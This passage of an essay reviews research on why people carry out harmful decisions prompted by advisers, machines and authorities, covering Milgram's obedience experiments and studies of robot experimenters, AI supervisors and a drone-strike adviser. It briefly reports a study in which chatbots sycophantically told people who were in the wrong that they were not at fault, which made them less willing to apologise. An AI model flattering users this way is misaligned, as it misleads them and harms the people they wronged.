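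Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it. If participants had simply been following instructions, this advice should have lowered their reports. They seem to have followed advice only when it suited them.

Leib and colleagues also asked people how justifiable it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 41 after advice to lie and 28 after advice to be honest. When the researchers controlled for people's views on how acceptable, common and justifiable lying was, the gap in reported numbers between the two kinds of advice shrank from about 0.6 to 0.4. The share of responsibility people assigned to the adviser didn't help predict what they reported, and most people assigned the larger share to themselves.

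This looks more like moral justification than displacement of responsibility. The advice gave people a reason to lie, and they could accept that reason while still seeing themselves as responsible for the lie. But they answered these questions after reporting their rolls, so some may have been defending what they had just done.

People may also punish selfish behavior less if someone advised it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, 633 evaluators could spend up to 20 points to reduce the pay of someone who had kept money instead of sharing it with a charity. They spent 5.4 points on average if the person had received no advice, 4.3 if the advice had been to keep the money, and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to share. It didn't matter whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

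Evaluators spent 2.2 points on punishing people who had shared the money against advice, slightly more than the 1.9 they spent on people who had shared it without any advice. The difference is tiny, but someone who rejects selfish advice and shares may get no credit for it.

A chatbot can also supply a justification after the harm is done. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writers they weren't at fault in 51% of cases.

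In a live experiment, 800 people then discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose chatbot didn't, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the less agreeable chatbot making people less self-righteous.

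A fraud score contains no praise, but an officer who feels uneasy about a suspension might describe it to a chatbot. These results suggest he would often hear that he had done the right thing. Participants also trusted the agreeable chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

### "The system is more accurate than people"

This sentence can serve as moral justification by presenting the suspension as part of treating every claimant fairly. It can also serve as advantageous comparison by comparing a wrong suspension with the mistakes of tired or prejudiced officials.

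An officer can also be justified in following the system. If it makes fewer and less damaging mistakes than officers do, overriding it on a hunch will hurt more people than following it.

Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean less damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. Working alone, the officers miss 25 frauds and wrongly suspend 15 honest families, making 40 mistakes. The system misses only 5 frauds but wrongly suspends 30 honest families, making 35 mistakes. It is more accurate, but it stops the income of twice as many honest families. Whether catching 20 more frauds justifies that harm is a moral question that comparing accuracy can't settle.

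Because the officer could open the payslips, he also needs to compare using the score alone with using the score and the payslips together. A tool that is good on average can still be a poor guide when a person has evidence against it, as it was for the pathologists who gave up correct estimates for wrong ones.

An outsider can't easily tell whether the officer believes the system is more accurate than he is or merely finds the claim useful. If he accepts every high score at once but looks for reasons to doubt the low ones, which are inconvenient for him, that suggests he doesn't believe it. The donation experiment used a similar test for whole groups, by checking whether people's opinion of the AI rose when they had a use for it.

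### Operators with nothing to gain

Most of these people stood to gain something. The dice players earned more by lying, and those who divided ten dollars kept whatever they didn't give away. The officer's salary stays the same whether or not the cleaner gets her benefits, so he may feel no temptation that he would need to excuse.

The cadets at the radar screen fit that view, since feeling less responsible didn't make them significantly more willing to attack. A weaker sense of responsibility may do little harm in someone who doesn't want to do the harmful thing.

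The people who carried out instructions in the dice and tax games are an even closer match for operators, because they acted on somebody else's wishes. Most refused instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing could cost them a bonus. But those instructions were explicit. The officer sees no explicit instruction to suspend an honest woman, so he has to work out for himself that something may be wrong before he can refuse.

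Pressing the button also benefits him in ways his salary doesn't reflect. It is quicker than reading payslips, clears a file from his queue and protects him if the cleaner turns out to be a fraud. The donation study suggests that some people will hand a decision to a machine without any financial reward, perhaps to avoid the discomfort of making it. The people who argued with a friend or relative weren't seeking money either. They wanted only to be in the right.

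If operators use advice as the dice players did, they should follow harmful recommendations most readily when doing so also takes less work. An officer who can suspend payments with one click but must write a paragraph to leave them running would find the score persuasive. If he had to write the paragraph to suspend them instead, he might start to notice faults in the same score. None of these studies tested this prediction. A test would show how far the findings about greedy dice players apply to people who just want to get through their files.

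## What the competing explanations of obedience predict for operators

Like the benefits officer, who gains nothing by stopping an honest woman's payments, the people in Stanley Milgram's experiments gained nothing by giving a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Milgram never threatened them, yet most of them carried on in the best-known version. Psychologists still disagree about why, and their explanations predict different behavior from an operator who gets his instructions from a machine.

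### Milgram's experiment and its variations

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes advertising for people to help with a study of memory at Yale University. Each participant met an actor posing as another volunteer, and a rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter, a stern man in a grey coat, had the learner strapped into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested him on pairs of words and had to give him a shock for every mistake, each 15 volts stronger than the last, up to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks, but the teacher didn't know that.

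In the standard script, the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150 and was screaming by 270. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four phrases in a fixed order. He began with "Please continue", then said "The experiment requires that you continue", then told the teacher that continuing was essential, and finally said "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the experiment ended.

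Milgram ran 23 versions, most with 40 participants and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. These are the versions that bear most on operators:

| What happened in this version | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
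| The participant pressed the switch, with the learner next door (best-known version) | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| The experiment took place in a shabby commercial office | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| The experimenter left and recorded instructions replaced him | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| The participant held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| The experimenter left after telling the participant to continue | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
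| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| A fellow participant suggested the shock levels | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| The participant chose the shock levels freely | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The building may have made very little difference to obedience in Milgram's experiments. The rate fell from 65% to 47.5% when he moved from Yale to the commercial office, but it was 50% when he repeated the Yale version with different actors. The drop to 47.5% is one of two results here that writers often use to argue that people obey because of an authority's prestige.

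The 20% rate comes from a version in which a fellow participant only suggested shock levels and left the decision to the teacher, though some accounts describe it as the result when the experimenter had no academic standing. In another version, the experimenter put a fellow participant in charge of the levels before leaving, and 11 of 20 people went to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* found that the setting had no independent effect. Whether anybody told the participant to increase the shocks mattered most.

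When a screen shows the officer only a fraud score, he has to decide what to do about it. Adding "Recommended action: suspend" also gives him a direction, and in Milgram's laboratory very few people gave the maximum shock without one. The comparison isn't exact, because participants who were free to choose the shock level had no reason to give strong shocks, while the officer has a queue to clear.

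All these rates depend on how Milgram designed the experiment. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique, cites research suggesting that he adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience. But Milgram reported that nearly everyone went to the end in his pilot studies, where the learner made no protest, so he added protests to make people resist. Both accounts may be true. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four phrases, and some participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. We can therefore learn more from the differences between versions than from the 65% rate, though samples of 20 and 40 make even those differences uncertain.

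Modern researchers usually stop obedience experiments at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger introduced this shorter procedure in 2009 because about four in five of Milgram's participants who passed that point continued to the final shock. Uzelac and Yang's teaching chapter *Obedience to Authority* reports that 70% of Burger's participants were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

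### Seeing oneself as an instrument

Milgram's own explanation was the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument of someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. When the researchers asked participants why they had continued, a typical answer was that they would never have done it on their own and were only doing what they were told. Milgram thought this answer showed how many people really think once they are in a subordinate position.

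Milgram's agentic state is close to Bandura's displacement of responsibility, but a person can displace responsibility for a single act, whereas Milgram described a change in how a person sees his whole role. He also thought that people in this state keep their moral sense but apply it to how well they serve the authority. His participants, for example, took care in pronouncing the words and operating the switches. An officer in this state could feel ashamed of filling in a form badly but feel nothing about the suspension.

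This explanation fits the version in which someone else pressed the switch well. Almost everyone continued to the end, and participants said the responsibility belonged to the person who gave the shocks. The officer can similarly say that the responsibility belongs to the payment software.

Milgram also noticed that people treated the experiment as a force beyond anyone's control. One participant kept repeating, "It's got to go on." When the experimenter said the experiment required something, people didn't ask whose experiment it was. Milgram called this "counter-anthropomorphism", which means treating something people made and run as if no human were behind it. An officer does the same when he thinks the system requires a suspension and forgets that his manager chose the threshold.

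Many psychologists now doubt that participants were in such a state. Participants trembled, sweated and laughed nervously, and many stressed the correct answer to help the learner. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco et al., 2018) reports similar helping when the learner was a virtual character. These observations are evidence against the idea that obedient people become oblivious to their victim. They are weaker evidence against what Milgram wrote, because he described participants who were certain they were doing wrong and still couldn't break with the experimenter.

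The way participants assigned responsibility is harder to reconcile with Milgram's theory of the agentic state. He asked them to divide it between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) acknowledge that those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. They defend the theory by arguing that people answered only after the shocks, when they had begun to blame themselves. That is plausible, but it means Milgram's ratings can't confirm what participants felt while giving the shocks. The later coercion experiments give the theory better support because orders greatly lowered people's sense of responsibility, though they don't establish that this loss made anyone obey.

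### Following a cause

Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher have proposed almost the opposite explanation. Their theory of engaged followership holds that people follow harmful instructions because they identify with a cause and its leaders. On this account, Milgram's participants knew they were hurting the learner but continued because they believed in science, saw the experimenter as its representative, and thought the research was worth it.

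Much of the case rests on the experimenter's four phrases. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney point out that compliance fell as the phrases sounded more like orders. If people had wanted to obey, the clearest order should have worked best, but the last phrase, the only direct command, never worked in Burger's experiment.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because only people who had already resisted three times heard the fourth phrase. Almost anything the experimenter said to them then would probably have failed. Haslam and colleagues also compared the phrases in an experiment and found that the appeal to what the experiment required worked best. Grzyb and Dolinski object that this study took place online, put participants under no real pressure and involved no harm to anyone.

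They add that a polite request from someone in authority can amount to a command. They also think participants rebelled at the fourth phrase because it broke a promise that they could leave at any time. This explains Burger's results better than Milgram's, because Uzelac and Yang list repeated reminders of the right to withdraw among the changes Burger made.

In his notebooks, Milgram wondered whether "cooperation" might be a better word than "obedience". His papers at Yale contain participants' responses after he had told them the study's real purpose. Many were reconciled to what they had done, and some were enthusiastic about having contributed. But the enthusiasm came after he had explained how important the work was, so it is poor evidence of why people had kept pressing the switches.

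Differences between versions of the experiment also provide evidence. In a 2012 paper presented in the Association for Psychological Science's *Not Obedience But Followership*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith asked social psychologists and students to estimate how far participants in 15 versions would have identified with the experimenter or the learner. More participants had gone to 450 volts in versions where the raters expected them to identify with the experimenter. But the raters were guessing about people they had never met, and moving the learner closer also changes much besides identification.

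*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory more directly in four studies. Participants had to choose an insulting word, such as "lazy" or "cruel", for each of up to 30 photographs of groups of people. The first photograph showed the Ku Klux Klan and the last a family walking in a park, so the task became steadily more unpleasant. Participants could stop at any time, and the researchers counted how many photographs they completed.

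In the first three studies, some participants read that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science, which people tend to see as less scientific. As the theory predicts, those helping neuroscience completed more trials in the first study, which had 198 postgraduate students. They averaged 22.8 trials, compared with 18.1 for those helping social science.

In the second study the averages were 27.5 and 25.8, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had left out 124 of the 520 participants because they weren't confident those people had understood the task. With everyone included, the effect disappeared.

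The third study, with 382 people, found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that social science had gained prestige by December 2020, when governments were relying on it to slow the spread of Covid. Participants did rate the two sciences as equally important, but they still saw neuroscience as the "harder" science, the contrast the first two studies had relied on. Finding the study worthwhile barely correlated with how far people went (0.08). Taking part mainly for the money was a slightly better predictor (0.16).

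The fourth study dropped the comparison and asked 306 people about their experience. Those who saw the study as proper science also trusted the researchers more and disliked the task less, and people with these attitudes tended to complete more trials. But participants answered after they had finished or given up, so those who had insulted thirty groups of strangers may have justified it to themselves afterward as being for a good cause.

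### The dispute over engaged followership

If people hurt the learner for the sake of science, they should be less willing to do it for marketing. In *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran the shorter Milgram procedure inside and outside a university, presenting it as either science or marketing research. Neither the place nor the stated purpose made a significant difference to obedience, which was close to the levels Milgram had found.

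This counts against engaged followership but doesn't refute it. So many people comply in the shorter procedure that a noble purpose could increase the number only slightly. Uzelac and Yang describe this problem in an earlier Polish experiment, where 90% of participants complied fully. The theory's defenders could also argue that people identified with the researcher in front of them, whatever he was studying. But if any purpose will do, the theory is of little use for predicting which causes lead people to do harm.

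Researchers also disagree about how to interpret what Milgram's participants told interviewers. Hollander and Turowetz found that only 11 of 46 spontaneously cited the importance of the experiment to explain their behaviour. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher accept that relatively few people mentioned commitment, but note that participants said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. They argue that this still supports the theory, because people tend to trust those they identify with. Hollander and Turowetz replied in *Multiple compliant processes* (2018) that more than one process was at work.

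Hollander and Turowetz seem to have the stronger argument. Someone who trusts that nothing serious will happen may be wrong about the facts, but he hasn't decided that a serious harm is worth it. If the officer assumes that his department would never let him cut off an honest family, he is making an error of judgment, which we can explain without a noble cause.

Grzyb and Dolinski call the evidence for engaged followership very weak. They point out that in one of the versions of Milgram's experiment with the most obedience, the raters in the 2012 study thought participants would have identified more with the learner than with the experimenter. If the theory were right, most people in that version should have refused. The theory's defenders could answer that relative identification still predicts which versions produce more obedience, even if it doesn't predict the rate in each.

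Grzyb and Dolinski's other objections are less convincing. People can believe in a cause and hate what it requires of them, so the stress and hesitation that Grzyb and Dolinski cite do not contradict the view that participants were committed followers. In the virtual-reality replication, participants who identified more with science hesitated more and helped the learner more, although they reported less stress.

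The new experiment in the same paper tested whether people obey less when they feel responsible for the learner. Milgram's "teachers" had not taught the learner anything, so they were really examiners. The researchers had 40 participants spend about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before the test, while another 40 only tested him. Nine of the 40 teachers refused to go all the way to 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 examiners, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

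The teachers did need significantly more prompting to continue. But Grzyb and Dolinski greatly overstate the effect when they conclude that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" people's behaviour. In one of their own analyses, the refusal figures were about seven times more probable if teaching made no difference than if it made one. An officer who had helped the cleaner fill in her claim might hesitate longer before suspending it, but this experiment gives little reason to expect him to refuse.

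They also argue that engaged followership makes no clear prediction here. Teaching the learner might have made participants identify more with the research or with him. The same ambiguity would arise in the benefits office, where an officer could identify with the department, the taxpayers or the people whose claims he handles.

### Avoiding a scene

Perhaps participants knew they should stop but couldn't face telling the experimenter. To break off, they had to imply to a polite scientist's face that he was doing something terrible. Milgram wrote that they dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude". In 2024, Nestar Russell and the philosopher Raphaël Künstler made this fear central to their explanation of obedience.

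Künstler compared versions of the experiment in which participants had to clash directly with the experimenter to stop and versions in which they didn't. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, an average of 54.61% of people went to the end in the first group and 11.25% in the second. But the versions also differed in other ways. When participants chose the shock levels themselves, for example, they had nobody to defy, but they also had nobody telling them to go higher. *Meta-Milgram* suggests that the missing instruction mattered a great deal.

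The versions in which the experimenter left the room are more informative, because he had told participants to continue. With him gone, 22.5% went to the end. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes a later analysis of Milgram's results, which also found that people obeyed more when the experimenter was close and less when the learner was close.

In one of these versions the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 37.5% went to the end. This was the closest Milgram came to replacing the authority with a machine. More people obeyed the recording than an experimenter who had simply left, but with 40 people in each version, that difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates were well below 65%.

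The experimenter's presence can't be the only influence, since he stood in the same room whether the learner was behind a wall or within reach. Grzyb and Dolinski describe participants as wanting to avoid both hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter. Bringing the learner closer makes hurting him feel worse, and sending the experimenter away makes it easier to disappoint him. This account doesn't depend on the agentic state, though Grzyb and Dolinski defend that idea too.

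In *Understanding the Actions of Milgram's Subjects in Terms of Anscombe's Conception*, Künstler (2024) argues that participants were applying a rule instead of obeying orders, an explanation that fits offices very well. Before the first shock, they had accepted that every wrong answer meant another 15 volts. On this account, each mistake then obliged them to give the next shock without being told to, and refusing meant breaking a commitment. The experimenter had power because he could release them from that commitment, which he declined to do. In one of Milgram's recorded sessions, a participant held the learner's hand on the plate and gave every shock without any encouragement.

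Künstler admits that this is a research programme and not yet a theory. But if he is right, an operator can do harm without anyone ordering him to. The officer agreed in training that scores above 0.8 lead to a suspension. When the cleaner's score is 0.87, the officer may feel bound by that agreement, and the screen can't release him from it.

### What each explanation predicts

None of these theories was designed for people who take advice from machines, so the predictions in this table are inferences.

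| Question | Agentic state | Engaged followership | Fear of confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a faceless system easier to refuse than a person? | Yes, unless the operator thinks a legitimate authority stands behind it | Only if it weakens his identification with the cause | Yes, unless refusing leads to a clash with a manager |
| Does belief in the mission matter more than the machine's authority? | No | Yes | Both matter less than how awkward it is to refuse |
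| Do commands work worse than requests? | No | Yes | They make little difference on a screen |
| How does the operator feel about the harm? | Not responsible, though perhaps proud of his careful work | Responsible for something worthwhile, and proud | Uneasy, because he thinks he should have refused |
| What does he do if nobody will notice a refusal? | Obeys less as the authority grows more remote | Carries on | Quietly refuses |

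Of the competing explanations, the agentic state gives the least certain prediction about faceless systems. Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter was away, so the officer should be less likely to obey a score on a screen than a supervisor standing beside him. But counter-anthropomorphism suggests the opposite, because he can argue with a supervisor but may treat a requirement that seems to come from nobody as a fact about the world.

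An operator who fears confrontation should find a machine easy to refuse, because he can't offend it. But he may have to explain every override to his manager, and he might accept every recommendation just to avoid those conversations. Someone watching him might think he was in awe of the machine.

The wording of the advice matters most if engaged followership is right. "You must suspend this claim" should then work less well than "Help us protect public money". On this theory, an office that replaced the commands on its screens with friendly reminders of the department's mission, out of caution, would make its officers more willing to do harm.

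An operator who says he is proud of his work could be in the agentic state or an engaged follower, so a researcher would have to ask what he is proud of. An officer in the agentic state is proud of having processed the file properly, and would be just as proud of approving it if the procedure required that. An engaged follower is proud of the money he has saved. If the department announced that it no longer cared about fraud, the officer in the agentic state would adapt, but the engaged follower would object.

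A better test would let half the officers override the system silently and require the others to telephone a manager first. If refusals are much more common in the silent group, the officers who had to call were probably complying to avoid a confrontation. Researchers could also tell some officers that the system protects money for poor families and tell others only that the department requires its use. Engaged followership predicts more suspensions among those told about poor families. An experiment that varied both could show whether officers who believe in the mission still suspend doubtful claims when they can override the system silently.

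The three explanations may also apply to different people in the same office, or to one person at different times. *Meta-Milgram* found eight independent influences on obedience, including the experimenter's distance, the learner's closeness and the behaviour of other teachers. Any theory that covers only the authority or only the victim leaves out about half of these influences. The cadets at the radar screen felt less responsible with a machine's help but didn't become significantly more willing to attack, which is another reason not to rely on the agentic state alone.

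### Whether the operator thinks the harm is right

Engaged followership and moral disengagement both explain how decent people do harm, but they describe different states of mind. An engaged follower has considered the harm and thinks it is right, or at least worth it. Haslam and colleagues write that harm-doers are "convinced they are doing good". A morally disengaged person leaves that judgment to someone else or never quite makes it.

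The difference should show in what people do without instructions. Haslam and colleagues cite historical research on Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps and later claimed that he had only followed orders. When his superior Heinrich Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary, Eichmann challenged him. Someone who merely wanted to be free of responsibility would have welcomed the delay.

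In the benefits office, an engaged follower might search for suspicious claims that the system didn't flag because they scored 0.79. A disengaged officer would be glad the system hadn't flagged them. If the cleaner came to the counter, the follower might explain why the suspension was necessary, while the disengaged officer would probably let a colleague deal with her.

The two theories partly overlap on moral justification, one of Bandura's eight mechanisms, because it too can leave a person proud of the harm. If an officer says he is protecting public money, Bandura could say that this worthy purpose stops him from applying a standard that would otherwise have restrained him, while Haslam and Reicher could say that the cause has become part of his identity and he is applying the standards that come with it.

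Timing might help distinguish these explanations. An engaged follower is willing to do harm because he already believes in the cause. A person can also find a worthy purpose afterwards, when he needs one. Milgram's participants praised the research once he had explained it to them, which fits either account, and Grzyb and Dolinski suspect that they were protecting their self-esteem. Some also turned against the learner after shocking him, and Milgram often heard comments like "so stupid and stubborn he deserved to get shocked." A commitment to science doesn't require blaming the victim in this way.

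The distinction also affects what might change an operator's mind. An engaged follower who wants public money to reach honest people has a reason to care about the payslips, because they show that the suspension is working against his cause. He might be the easiest to persuade, unless he has come to identify with catching cheats. A disengaged officer may just avoid thinking about any further evidence of the harm.

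## Whether people carry out harmful instructions from machines

The benefits officer may suspend the cleaner's payments because he sees himself as an instrument of his department, because he believes in catching fraud, or because he dreads explaining a refusal to his manager. Several teams have run experiments in which a machine tells people to do something harmful or advises them on a decision that could hurt someone. None of these teams set out to compare the three explanations, and their results seem to conflict. In one laboratory, people obeyed a robot as readily as a professor. In other studies, people resisted unethical instructions from AI supervisors. But when people made decisions about a simulated drone strike, they usually changed their minds if a robot disagreed with them at random.

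### A robot in the experimenter's place

In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) replaced Milgram's experimenter with a humanoid robot. They used the shorter procedure that stops at 150 volts, so participants had ten switches to press. Twenty people took instructions from the robot and twenty from a professor.

Eighteen of the twenty people instructed by a robot pressed all ten switches, as did eighteen of the twenty instructed by a professor. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two people who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, while the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

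With groups this small, identical results are weak evidence that people find a robot as hard to refuse as a professor. If 18 of 20 people obey the professor, the number obeying the robot has to fall to 11 before the difference is statistically significant by Fisher's exact test. The short procedure also makes a difference harder to detect, because so many people complete it. In the later experiment by Grzyb and Dolinski, 90% of the examiners also obeyed a human.

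It is also doubtful that the authority belonged to the robot. Human researchers had recruited volunteers for a university study, and one of those researchers, Konrad Maj, supervised the whole experiment. The robot followed the team's script. A participant could reasonably assume that qualified people had approved the robot's instructions and would step in if anything went wrong. In that case he was obeying the university, and the robot was only relaying its instructions. To test this, researchers would have to keep the robot's words the same and vary whether people seemed to have approved them, for example by having a staff member walk in and say that nobody had planned these instructions.

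Two of the explanations fit the result easily. If people obey because they see themselves as instruments of an authority, a robot should work about as well as a professor, provided a respected institution backs it. People who shock the learner for the sake of science can also do it for a robot that represents science. Fear of confrontation fits less well, since people don't have to worry about offending a robot. When Milgram replaced the experimenter with recorded instructions, obedience was well below its usual level. Perhaps the participants who faced the robot were still afraid of disappointing the people who had programmed it.

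When the task was boring, people obeyed a robot less often than a human. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025), 63% of people obeyed a humanoid robot and 75% obeyed a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. The gap was bigger in an earlier experiment of this kind at the University of Manitoba, where participants had to change the endings of file names from "jpg" to "png" in batches that grew from ten files to 5,000. The experimenter, either a human or a small robot, urged them on with phrases modelled on Milgram's, and 86% obeyed the human and 46% the robot.

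Renaming files hurts nobody, so these studies don't show how people respond to harmful orders. They do weaken the case that a robot has as much authority as a professor. A long, dull task gives people many chances to stop and little reason to continue except the experimenter's insistence, so it may reveal a weakness in the robot's authority that ten quick switches don't. The slower work also matters, because obedience rates don't measure how slowly people carry out the instructions they accept.

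### AI supervisors

Employees are less willing to do wrong for an AI supervisor than for a human one, according to *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023). The researchers found this difference throughout four experiments with 1,701 people in total. The first experiment suggested that this was because people saw less of a mind in the AI. In the next two, the researchers varied how much of a mind the supervisor seemed to have, first between two AI supervisors and then between two human ones. In the fourth, participants had real incentives and still resisted the AI more. The difference also depended on people's age and on how inclined they were to comply without dissent.

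This fits Bandura's original evidence for displacement, which came from cases where authorities accepted responsibility for the harm. Something that seems to have no mind can't accept responsibility, so it stays with the employee. But the explanation may be more ordinary. When a human manager asks for something that looks wrong, an employee may suppose that she has reasons she hasn't mentioned. If he thinks the AI has no mind, he has less cause to suppose this and may conclude that it has made a mistake.

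In *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) found that people also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends something good. This is a good reason to doubt that people guard their morals more carefully against machines. In the first of their six experiments, 180 people imagined being junior employees at a company organising weekend environmental work. They said how many hours they would volunteer in a year, out of a possible 832. An email from either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" then recommended 416 hours, and they answered again.

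Xu and colleagues measured compliance as the share of the distance to the recommendation that a person moved:

compliance = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (recommendation − first answer)

Someone who first offered 100 hours and then raised the offer to 258 would score 0.5, because they had moved halfway to 416. The average score was 0.67 with the human manager and 0.34 with the algorithm. That difference was only just statistically significant, and it fell slightly short of significance once the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. In the next experiment, 172 students received a recommendation to walk 14,000 steps a day for charity, and the average scores were 0.64 with the human and 0.45 with the AI.

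The researchers traced the difference to evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you. People felt less of it with an AI supervisor. In the first experiment, participants were told that the algorithm assessed employees' performance every day, just as the manager did, so they can't have felt less apprehension because it had no power over them. Compliance was higher when the AI seemed more human, or when the participant tended to see human qualities in machines.

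Fear of confrontation explains these results better than the other theories. An employee who doesn't fear confrontation with an algorithm can ignore its instructions, whether they are to give to charity or to falsify a report. The resistance that Lanz and colleagues found may therefore be due to AI supervisors' weak authority more than to employees' consciences.

Operators may not resist machines by instinct. Xu's participants answered to an algorithm and only had to imagine ignoring it. The benefits officer answers to a manager, who sees how often he overrides the score and may well think badly of him for it. His evaluation apprehension, or fear of being judged, can therefore be as strong as ever, even though the score comes from a machine.

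### A robot's opinion about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which a robot adviser strongly influenced people, even though it had no power to punish them. The first involved 135 students in a laboratory and the second 423 adults online.

Each participant took part in 12 simulated drone flights. On every flight, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde (~) for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own answer, which disagreed with the participant's in half the trials regardless of who was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

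To make participants take their decisions seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths too, so participants couldn't avoid harm by never firing. When the robot introduced itself, it said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

| | Laboratory | Online |
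|---|---|---|
| Right before hearing the robot's answer | 72% | 65% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

The loss of accuracy applies only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. People hardly ever changed their answers when it agreed, so their accuracy fell by roughly half as much over the whole task, which is still a large drop given that the robot's answers were random.

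How human the robot looked made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than the same robot on a screen. Online, people changed 68% of their answers when a humanlike robot with facial expressions disagreed with them, and 65% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

These participants look mistaken rather than morally disengaged. They changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. Those who changed had started with a confidence of about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who didn't. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is sensible for someone who half remembers a symbol to defer to a partner they think has a better memory, even if they turn out to be wrong about the partner. Deferring may not even count as automation bias in the strict sense, because the photograph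 was shown again without its symbol, so participants had nothing to check the robot's answer against, and they never found out who had been right.

Holbrook and colleagues also argue that people trusted the robot's competence and weren't simply deferring to an authority, because those who thought it more intelligent changed their minds more often. But participants rated its intelligence after the last trial, when those who had reversed several decisions about killing on its advice had a reason to think it intelligent.

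One result suggests that moral restraint still affected people's decisions. Participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first seen enemies, which means the robot was less likely to talk people into an attack than out of one.

### Labels that made no difference

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) found that vision software had no detectable influence on Australian cadets. In August and September 2024, after a pilot study the year before, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger approached carrying a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets had orders to shoot only if they positively identified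 hostile intent, and they fired by clicking a mouse.

Some clips showed boxes and labels like those vision software draws around objects it recognises. The researchers made some labels correct and others wrong. Neither kind significantly changed how often cadets made the right decision.

In the series with the rifle and the camera, cadets made many more mistakes when the stranger held the camera, which means they shot people who posed no threat. A correct label might have prevented some of those shots, but there is no sign that it did. The experiment had so few cadets that it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

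Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets discounted the labels because the instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot also said it could be wrong and people followed it anyway. More convincingly, they also suggest that the cadets could watch the stranger and trusted what they saw, whereas Holbrook's participants had only the memory of a symbol that had vanished in less than a second. A label is also easier to ignore than a robot's opinion, because it only names an object and the cadet still has to decide what to do. The robot said whether the target was an enemy and repeated its objection if the participant didn't give way.

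### A human adviser for comparison

Neither of these studies included a human adviser, so they don't show whether a machine has more influence than a person would. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 62 US military cadets. The cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre alongside an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

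The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths. At one extreme, all the soldiers died and all the civilians lived, for a total of six million deaths. At the other, all the civilians died and all the soldiers lived, for a total of four million. In the three options in between, some soldiers and some civilians died. After the cadets had chosen, the assistant advised them in writing to keep the total as low as possible, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

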